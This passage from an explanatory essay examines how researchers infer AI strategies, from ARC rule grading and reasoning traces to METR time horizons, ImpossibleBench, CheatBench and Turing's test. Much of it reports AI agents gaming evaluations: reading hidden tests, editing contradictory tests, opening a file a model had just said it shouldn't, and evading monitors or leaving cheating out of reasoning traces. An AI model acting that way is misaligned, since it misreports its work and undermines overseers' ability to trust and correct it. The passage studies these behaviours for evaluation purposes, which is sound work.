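The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the main comparison they could also run Python code. People then graded each rule:

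- *correct-intended* if it fits the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind;
- *correct-unintended* if it fits the examples in some other way;
- *incorrect* if it doesn't fit the examples.

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person and the three models, working from text, gave these rules:

| Solver | Rule, in short | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | correct-intended |
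| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits all the examples, but it led to the wrong grid on the test. An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Three invented rows show how this rule can succeed and fail:

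| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

The digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so this rule might give a different answer if someone renumbered the colours without changing the picture.

### Right answers from unintended rules

With text input, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People got 73% in an earlier study that showed them images. The table gives the grades, in percent, of the rules behind the correct grids.

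| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The human figure is the least reliable of these because nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to grade. Excluding those rules raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers.

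People might also have used the digits if they had seen digits instead of colours, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning a different claim, that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. The rules the models stated are enough to cast doubt on that claim.

Comparing the share of correct grids with the share of intended rules across all 480 tasks shows how far accuracy can overstate or understate a model's grasp of the intended rules. The values for text in the last column are derived from the published breakdown of the grades.

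| | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. More than half of o3's wrong answers in text came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples but typically failed on the new grid, as a shortcut does when the regularity it relies on disappears.

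With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. These errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. o3's accuracy of 29.2% therefore understates how often it grasped the concepts, because on many tasks it found the rule but failed to read or draw the grid correctly.

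The unintended rules varied widely. Some used the numerical order of the colour codes. In a task about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the size of the box around it. This rule worked on the examples, but a small change to the shapes would break it. For tasks about three-dimensional stacks, 71% of the rules that fitted the examples in text were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across all concepts.

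The researchers also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The symbols leave each puzzle unchanged, so the model must have benefited from the digits. It may have used their numerical order, or it may have seen many more grids written in digits during training. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

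### How stable the grades are

Grading a rule takes judgement. To check consistency, four annotators independently graded 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% on average. Some agreement would happen by chance, since most rules fall into one or two grades. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average here was 0.70, which implies that about 49% agreement would be expected by chance. Agreement at this level is good enough for comparing 27% with 7%, but differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

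The models were less consistent than the annotators. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, in text and without Python. The overall percentages hardly changed, but a model's rule received the same grade in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of tasks. For o3, two runs on the same task agreed 68% of the time. If o3 had drawn its type of rule at random, with the same proportions on every task, they would have agreed about 47% of the time. So the task partly determines which kind of rule o3 states, but chance also has a large effect. It is reasonable to report the share of tasks on which o3 gives unintended rules, but much less reasonable to infer its strategy for a particular task from a single run.

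The researchers graded no rules from newer models. The percentages describe three systems from 2025 and may be quite different for their successors.

### Brute force and numerical tricks

People graded thousands of rules for this study, which few research groups can afford. Other groups have a language model do the sorting. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave seven models 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from a website and had o3 judge whether each solution used brute force. Brute force here means searching through possibilities until one works, rather than finding an insight that simplifies the problem.

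One of the puzzles asks for a six-digit number. A long clue describes the sum of the number and five rearrangements of its digits, which together are its six rotations. Each digit appears once in each place, so the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23 and the total is 2,555,553. The human solution used this clue first, which left few candidates. o3 used it last, writing out all six rotations and adding them up. Both methods are valid, but only the human one would still be practical if there were too many candidates to check.

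All seven models solved many puzzles without brute force, but each sometimes used it where the human solution did not. The stronger models generally used it less. A prompt asking for rigorous mathematics also reduced it, but the prompt explicitly discouraged brute force and guesswork, so a model could comply by changing only its write-up. A judge who sees only the write-up can't tell whether the model also changed how it solved the puzzle.

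Han and colleagues also had o3 divide solutions to the 30 hardest mathematical puzzles into "creative" and "rudimentary" steps. DeepSeek V3's solutions averaged 4.0 creative steps and o3's averaged 2.0, but o3 solved 21 of the 29 puzzles counted for it, while DeepSeek V3 solved 10 of 26. The number of creative steps is therefore a poor measure of how good a strategy is.

A low number of steps can be equally misleading. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic problems that are better solved with an efficient numerical trick. They call these tricks "shortcuts", but most are not shortcuts in the sense of relying on an incidental regularity. For example, 98 × 34 is 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, or 3,400 − 68 = 3,332. This takes fewer steps than ordinary multiplication, and it works because multiplication distributes over subtraction. Someone who uses it probably understands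 more about numbers than someone who only follows the standard procedure.

The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice items, with numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits. Each item comes in three versions, in which a trick works well, helps a little or doesn't help. The researchers tested five fairly small models. When asked to reason step by step, the models used a trick in 20% to 39% of their answers to the four-digit items designed for one. When the prompt encouraged intuition and easy calculations, they did so in 68% to 86%. On eight-digit items designed for a trick, the second prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the two smallest models gained nothing or became less accurate.

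A model can know a good strategy but not use it until someone suggests it. Researchers need several prompts to support a claim about what a model is able to do, because a single prompt shows only what it does by default.

Knowing when a trick applies is a separate ability. The researchers showed the models a problem and asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make it much faster to solve. GPT-4o-mini said yes every time, so it scored 100% on the problems with a trick and 0% on those without one. Its overall score of 66% only reflects the share of problems that had a trick. The other four models also said yes to most of the problems without a trick.

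Some of those answers may be defensible. One of the benchmark's examples of a problem without a trick is 47 × 40, which many people would solve by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. By contrast, the trick for another item, 70 × 16, is to notice that the answer must end in 0 and that only one option does. This observation is sound, but it would be useless if the other options also ended in 0, so this trick does resemble the shortcuts in earlier sections.

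### Counting the elements of a reasoning trace

Labels such as "brute force" describe a whole solution, but *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025, since revised) divides reasoning into 28 elements from cognitive science. These include verification (checking a step), backtracking (returning to an earlier step after an error), selective attention (picking out the relevant details) and self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do).

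The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for these elements in 192,212 traces from 18 models. It marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). To compare the models with people, they wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Participants solved them while thinking aloud, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 of the models produced 450 traces for the same problems.

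Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more frequent in the traces than in the transcripts. The clearest exceptions were self-awareness and awareness of the situation. Part of the difference may come from the method, because people who think aloud tend to leave out well-practised steps, while the models wrote theirs down.

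In people, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in transcripts that led to a correct answer and 1.02 in the others, while in models the two averages differed by only 0.18. People whose reasoning has failed often sound confused, but a model's trace can stay orderly even when its answer is wrong. Readers who judge a trace by its coherence will therefore miss many errors.

Checking was a better sign of a correct answer. Verification averaged 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that checking made the answers correct. The models also checked less on open-ended problems, such as analysing a case, where there is no single result to recompute. If they made more of their errors on those problems, the type of problem would explain part of the difference.

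Li and colleagues also examined the order of the elements. On diagnosis problems, the models most often began by reasoning forward from the facts, whereas successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant features. To test whether the order matters, they turned the successful patterns into instructions and added them to the problems. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% in the five strongest models and fell by 3.6 points on average in the five weakest. The strongest models improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points.

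The result for dilemmas needs caution because these problems have no agreed answer. GPT-4.1 graded each response against a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may have improved the reasoning or made the responses more like Claude's. The gain of 5.9 points on well-structured problems is more convincing because the reference there was usually a known answer.

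These counts describe the text, so a sentence such as "let me check this" counts as verification whether or not the check affected the answer. An element is also only part of a strategy, since two models could both pick out relevant features but choose different ones.

### Whether the words match the process

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, but the model gave it only after answering. Explanations that come with the answer, like the rules in ConceptARC, or before it, like reasoning traces, are more likely to be faithful. They may still be unfaithful, because they are also text that a model has learned to produce.

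Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether each model's stated rule described the grid it had produced. With text input, it did for 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. When a model states an unintended rule and produces the wrong grid that follows from it, the model very probably used that rule or something close to it. But when the intended and unintended rules lead to the same grid, a match is no evidence that the model used either one. For example, a model could have found the middle colour by its position and then written down the rule about rare colours.

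A more direct test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it is and once with a hint towards a particular wrong option, such as a remark that an expert chose C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention this. Suppose that a model chooses an option other than C on 200 questions without the hint, and changes to C on 80 of them when the hint is added. If 24 of those 80 traces mention the hint, the model has reported it in 30% of the cases where it probably changed the answer.

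This calculation assumes that the cue caused all 80 changes. But answers also vary from run to run, as the ConceptARC grades did, so researchers need to ask the question twice without the cue. If 10 answers change to C without it, the cue explains only about 70 of the 80. If the 24 mentions all belong to those 70, the rate is 34%. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an admission, because a trace might mention the expert's choice, state that it will be ignored and then reach C by a doubtful argument.

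As Zhuang and colleagues note, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can be systematically unfaithful. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention the rigged calculator.

A model's written reasoning, or trace, can be better evidence of its strategy on hard tasks than on easy ones. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. But if it can't complete a long calculation in a single pass through the network, it has to write down intermediate results and read them again, so the trace is part of the process. Researchers can test this by changing a number in the middle of a trace and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that number.

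A trace is more reliable evidence of the steps a model needs to write down than of its reasons for taking them. In the six-digit puzzle, o3 could hardly have checked its candidates without writing down the rotations. But o3 doesn't explain in its solution why it left the most useful clue until last. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 ranks clues by length, a guess they could test by rewriting the same clue in fewer words.

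When a model's traces rarely mention the hints it used, a trace that doesn't mention a cue is weak evidence that the model ignored it. The traces still have some use.

### Language models as judges of strategy

Even a faithful trace has to be sorted correctly. Three of these studies used a language model to sort the traces, which could introduce further errors.

In *SenseMath*, GPT-4.1-mini decided whether an answer used a trick. The benchmark also includes a similar labelling task with 80 solutions of known type, and two models took it. GPT-4.1-mini recognised 91% of the solutions that used a trick and 92% of those that used ordinary calculation. GPT-4o-mini recognised 94% and 58%. If *p* is the true share of answers with a trick, *s* the share of these that the judge recognises and *e* the share of ordinary calculations that it wrongly calls tricks, the judge will report

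*sp* + *e*(1 − *p*).

With the two models' error rates, the same set of answers would give quite different results:

| True share of tricks | GPT-4.1-mini would report | GPT-4o-mini would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 42% |
| 30% | 33% | 58% |
| 80% | 74% | 84% |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini would flag tricks in 42% of the answers even if there were none. GPT-4.1-mini makes few enough errors that the main finding still holds. If its error rates on the labelling task also applied to the real answers, the reported 20% to 39% would correspond to a true share of about 14% to 37%, and the reported 68% to 86% would correspond to a true share of about 72% to 94%.

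The error rates may not carry over, because the two tasks used different instructions. The instructions for judging the real answers defined a trick as using approximation or skipping calculation, and excluded answers that calculate exact values. Two careful judges could disagree about whether solving 98 × 34 as 3,400 − 68 counts, since it uses a trick and gives an exact value. A judge that followed the wording closely would miss some of the strategies the benchmark was built to find. Small changes to a judge's instructions can have a large effect, as they did for the grader in the car-wash study.

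Judges may also favour solutions like their own. o3 judged the brainteaser solutions and was one of the seven models that wrote them, and GPT-4.1-mini did both in *SenseMath*. By o3's own labels, it was among the models that used brute force least. That may well be true, but a judge that rated its own style of reasoning as insightful would give the same result. Han and colleagues checked o3's verdicts on correctness for 20 solutions from each model and found no errors, but correctness is easier to judge because o3 could compare each solution with a human one. People could label a sample of solutions as brute force or not, without knowing which model wrote them, to test whether o3 labels too few of its own as brute force.

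Another experiment in the same study is a reason to be cautious about model judges in general. The researchers took puzzles that o3 had got wrong, told models that the correct human solution was flawed, and asked them to correct it using o3's incorrect one. In most cases the models complied and found fault with the correct solution. A model that accepts a false premise so easily may also accept the way a solution is described in its own text, for example when a search through cases is introduced as a key insight.

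Judging the rules in ConceptARC would be even harder, because the judge has to know which concept the designers intended and recognise it in unfamiliar wording. Beger and colleagues knew of no objective or automatic way to do this, so they graded the rules by hand.

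## Strategies of agents in games and long tasks

An *agent*, a system that acts step by step in a game or on a computer, leaves a record of its moves as well as a final result. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to interpret the moves of their pinball and *Breakout* agents. Researchers can also sort the moves into strategies, as psychologists have long done with animals in mazes.

### Routes to a hidden platform

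In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated the task in a square arena and trained small neural networks on it. At each step, an agent could turn, move forward or do nothing. It earned a reward only for reaching the platform, and each attempt lasted at most 200 steps. In the version they studied most, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall.

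The researchers drew each route as a picture and distinguished five kinds:

- *direct*, which leads to the platform with hardly any detours;
- *indirect*, which reaches it after a few detours;
- *corner test*, in which the agent first tries a corner, usually the one it is facing, and then corrects its course;
- *circling*, a steady loop around the arena that is likely to hit the platform eventually;
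- *stuck*, in which the agent barely moves.

The researchers labelled 100 to 200 pictures of each kind by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier labelled about 80% of a validation set correctly and was over 90% accurate at separating the first three kinds, which they consider spatial strategies, from the other two.

The researchers then ran ten agents from the same 100 starting positions at eight points in training. With the poster on the north wall, circling was common early in training, and direct routes and corner tests largely replaced it later. Rodents go through a similar change. The researchers suspect that some agents had early success with circling and came to depend on it.

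In another version, all four walls looked the same and there was no poster. The agents couldn't tell the corners apart, so their best strategy was to try one after another. They found the platform in the first corner they tried a quarter of the time, in the second a quarter of the time, and in the third or fourth half the time. The classifier labelled these attempts "direct", "corner test" and "circling" respectively. The agents used the same strategy every time, and the label depended only on which corner happened to hold the platform.

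Averaging over many attempts doesn't remove this error, because a lucky first guess always looks like a direct route. Changing the landmarks helps more. When each wall had its own colour, trained agents went straight to the platform from almost every starting position, which they could not have done by guessing corners.

### The length of task an agent can complete

Software agents are language models that write and run programs over many steps. Researchers often ask whether an agent solved its task or exploited a flaw in how the task was scored. Exploiting the flaw is a shortcut because it works only while the flaw remains. The evaluation organisation METR has to answer this question whenever it estimates a *time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

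An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

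P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. This doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

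An invented example shows how cheating affects the curve. Suppose an agent attempts 100 four-hour tasks. It solves 70 honestly, cheats successfully on 10 and fails 20. It also attempts 100 sixteen-hour tasks, of which it solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. The horizon depends on how the evaluators score the cheating:

| Cheating counts as | Success, 4-hour tasks | Success, 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
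|---|---|---|---|
| failure | 70% | 40% | 10 hours |
| nothing (run discarded) | 78% | 57% | 24 hours |
| success | 80% | 70% | 141 hours |

In the first row, the success rate passes 50% between the two lengths, so the data determine the horizon fairly well. In the last row, the agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, so the curve reaches 50% only at much greater lengths. Because the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the success rates changes the horizon a lot.

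### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, though its post gives no rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

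In METR's usual procedure, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three scoring rules gave these horizons:

| Cheating counts as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
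| nothing (run discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even before that, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore relied mainly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

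Horizons this long are uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to estimate a horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its horizon of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The human times for the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changes the horizon by a factor of more than 20.

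METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should make long horizons easier to estimate, while the open-ended ones need human judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

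### Tasks with no honest solution

METR's reviewers have to decide case by case whether a run was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this work by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers started with two sets of programming tasks, in which each task has a written description and *tests*, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. They then changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5, or there might be two tests, one requiring 4 and the other 5.

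An agent can pass such a task only by violating its description, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. The researchers told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty one. For the 349 harder tasks, which come from real software projects, they also confirmed that neither the original solution nor unchanged code could pass.

When tasks had contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. When the researchers altered only a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the harder tasks and 2.9% of 103 simpler ones. More capable models generally cheated more, but the two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

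Similar rates could come from different strategies. In Claude Opus 4's classification of the successful runs on contradictory tests, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used several less direct methods, such as writing code that treated the tests as special cases.

This design resembles a planted cue because the answer is known, and it has a similar weakness, which is that an agent may behave differently on a task that is obviously broken. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that an agent may repair an inconsistent test and say so openly, which is hardly dishonest. The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* forbade such repairs, so they were still violations, but "cheating" may be a harsh word for some of them. The design also can't show how often agents take shortcuts on tasks they could solve honestly.

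### Opportunities to cheat on possible tasks

Phan and colleagues therefore made tasks that look possible and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one, an agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. An agent that notices a pointer to the file hasn't cheated unless it tries to read the file. The table shows the cheating rates, in percent, of six of the nine agents in four of the benchmark's ten categories, with each agent's average over all ten.

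| | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol only on software engineering would have found no cheating. The averages hide these differences between categories and would change if the benchmark gave some categories more weight. One of the ten scores measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, rather than how often it cheats.

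What counts as cheating also depends on what the person setting the task expects. Reading an existing proof is sensible if they just want a proof, but not if they want to find out whether the agent can produce one. Phan and colleagues usually convey this expectation through the situation, such as a job interview, rather than an explicit ban, so some of the measured cheating could come from agents that misread the situation. That explanation doesn't fit one recorded run, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next step.

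### Cheating that nobody detects

Cheating rates usually include only the cases that evaluators find. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two ways of finding cheating in the same set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the records. Both methods found two of the cases, inspection alone found one more, and the language model alone found another two.

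Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If two searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> cases, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

The formula gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five cases METR found. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. Both searches could miss a subtle exploit that doesn't raise the score much, so the true number may well be higher.

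Language models can read far more records than people can, but they miss some problem runs and flag some harmless ones. METR (2025) tested them on MALT, a collection of agent records that people had reviewed. The best models caught 80% to 90% of the problem runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, such a monitor will flag eight or nine of them and about 50 honest runs, so people still have to check the flagged runs. Monitors detected cheating about as well without the agent's reasoning trace, probably because the exploit is visible in the code.

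When monitoring agents on the harder *ImpossibleBench* tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% of the cheating, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the monitor accepted the agent's explanation that its change would keep older software working. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning traces.

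Evaluators also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) counts failed attempts in cybersecurity tests, as well as web searches that name the particular challenge. An earlier study counted only successful cheating. If an agent tries to cheat in 80 of 1,000 runs and succeeds in 20, its cheating rate is 8% when failed attempts are included and 2% when they aren't. *ImpossibleBench* also counts only successes, so an agent that tries to trick the tests and fails gets the same score as one that never tries.

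A falling rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Changing the instructions and the tools

In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and in every run of one task from another collection. METR suggests the difference may be because agents could see the whole scoring program in the second collection, but those tasks were also harder and used different agent software.

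Access to answers has a similar effect. The US standards agency NIST describes a Scale AI test in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when the testers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on the original tasks, and mainly stopped the models that cheated by editing the tests.

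Instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. On the simpler *ImpossibleBench* tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. But o3 still cheated in most runs of one of METR's own tasks when told not to. The strict *ImpossibleBench* prompt may have worked better because it also told the model to stop and explain the fault instead. In support of this explanation, letting models end the task and call for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the harder tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

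A model's cheating rate in one test is a poor guide to its rate in another. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model in METR's comparison. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, it cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That difference could easily be chance. OpenAI ran its own test on coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports. Such actions aren't the same as cheating on a test, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

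A cheating rate measures how often an agent cheats with particular tasks, instructions and tools, rather than how capable it is. The prompts that changed GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% didn't significantly change how many of the original tasks models solved. Cheating on a task also doesn't mean that the agent couldn't have solved it. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often on altered tasks whose original versions were easy.

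METR's standard rule counts a run with cheating as a failure, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour result may understate what the model can do without cheating. Counting the same runs as successes credits it with work it didn't do. To find out which tasks it can solve, METR would have to remove the flaws the model exploited and run those tasks again.

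## What a measured strategy says about intelligence

METR had to find out how GPT-5.6 Sol passed its tests before it could estimate what the model is able to do. Many people want to go further and conclude from a system's strategy that the system is, or isn't, intelligent. This conclusion needs two premises:

1. The system uses strategy *S* on task *T*.
2. A system that uses *S* on *T* is intelligent (or is not).

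Heat maps, controlled tests and interventions can support the first premise. The second depends on what intelligence requires, and measuring the system can't settle that.

The second premise can fail even when the evidence for the first is excellent. Pfungst showed that Hans couldn't calculate, but Hans noticed head movements so slight that the questioners didn't know they were making them. His reliance on those movements is poor evidence that he was unintelligent for a horse. A system can also use different strategies at different times. In Beger and colleagues' repeated runs, o3 often stated different kinds of rule for the same puzzle. If stating the intended rule made a system intelligent, o3's intelligence would have changed from run to run.

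### Judging a machine by its answers

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the strategy. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the best-known version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

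The best argument for this approach is that people already judge each other's understanding by their answers. Turing notes that examiners use an oral examination to distinguish understanding from answers learned "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the poet's sonnet. The poet replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Such follow-up questions work like the controlled tests described earlier, because someone who has only memorised the poem can't answer them. If a machine kept answering them well, anyone who denied that it was thinking would be holding it to a standard that people don't apply to each other.

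Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the imitation game for that reason, so only success is informative. The game also gives a machine reasons to hide what it can do. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to 34,957 + 70,764 comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. He doesn't comment on the error, but he later suggests that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would give it away.

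### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that would pass any such test of limited length without being intelligent. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine then works like this:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
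2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

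Block's argument allows for intelligent beings that don't work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like people but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process and leaves the others open.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible conversations is

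(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Someone could add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of possibilities, but that is already a condition on the internal process.

Another objection to Block is that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves into the game against the other. The man will get one point from the two games, either from two draws or from a win and a loss. This would be an excellent result for an amateur, but anyone who learned his method would no longer take it as a sign of chess skill. People already treat performance as misleading when it merely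 repeats someone else's thinking.

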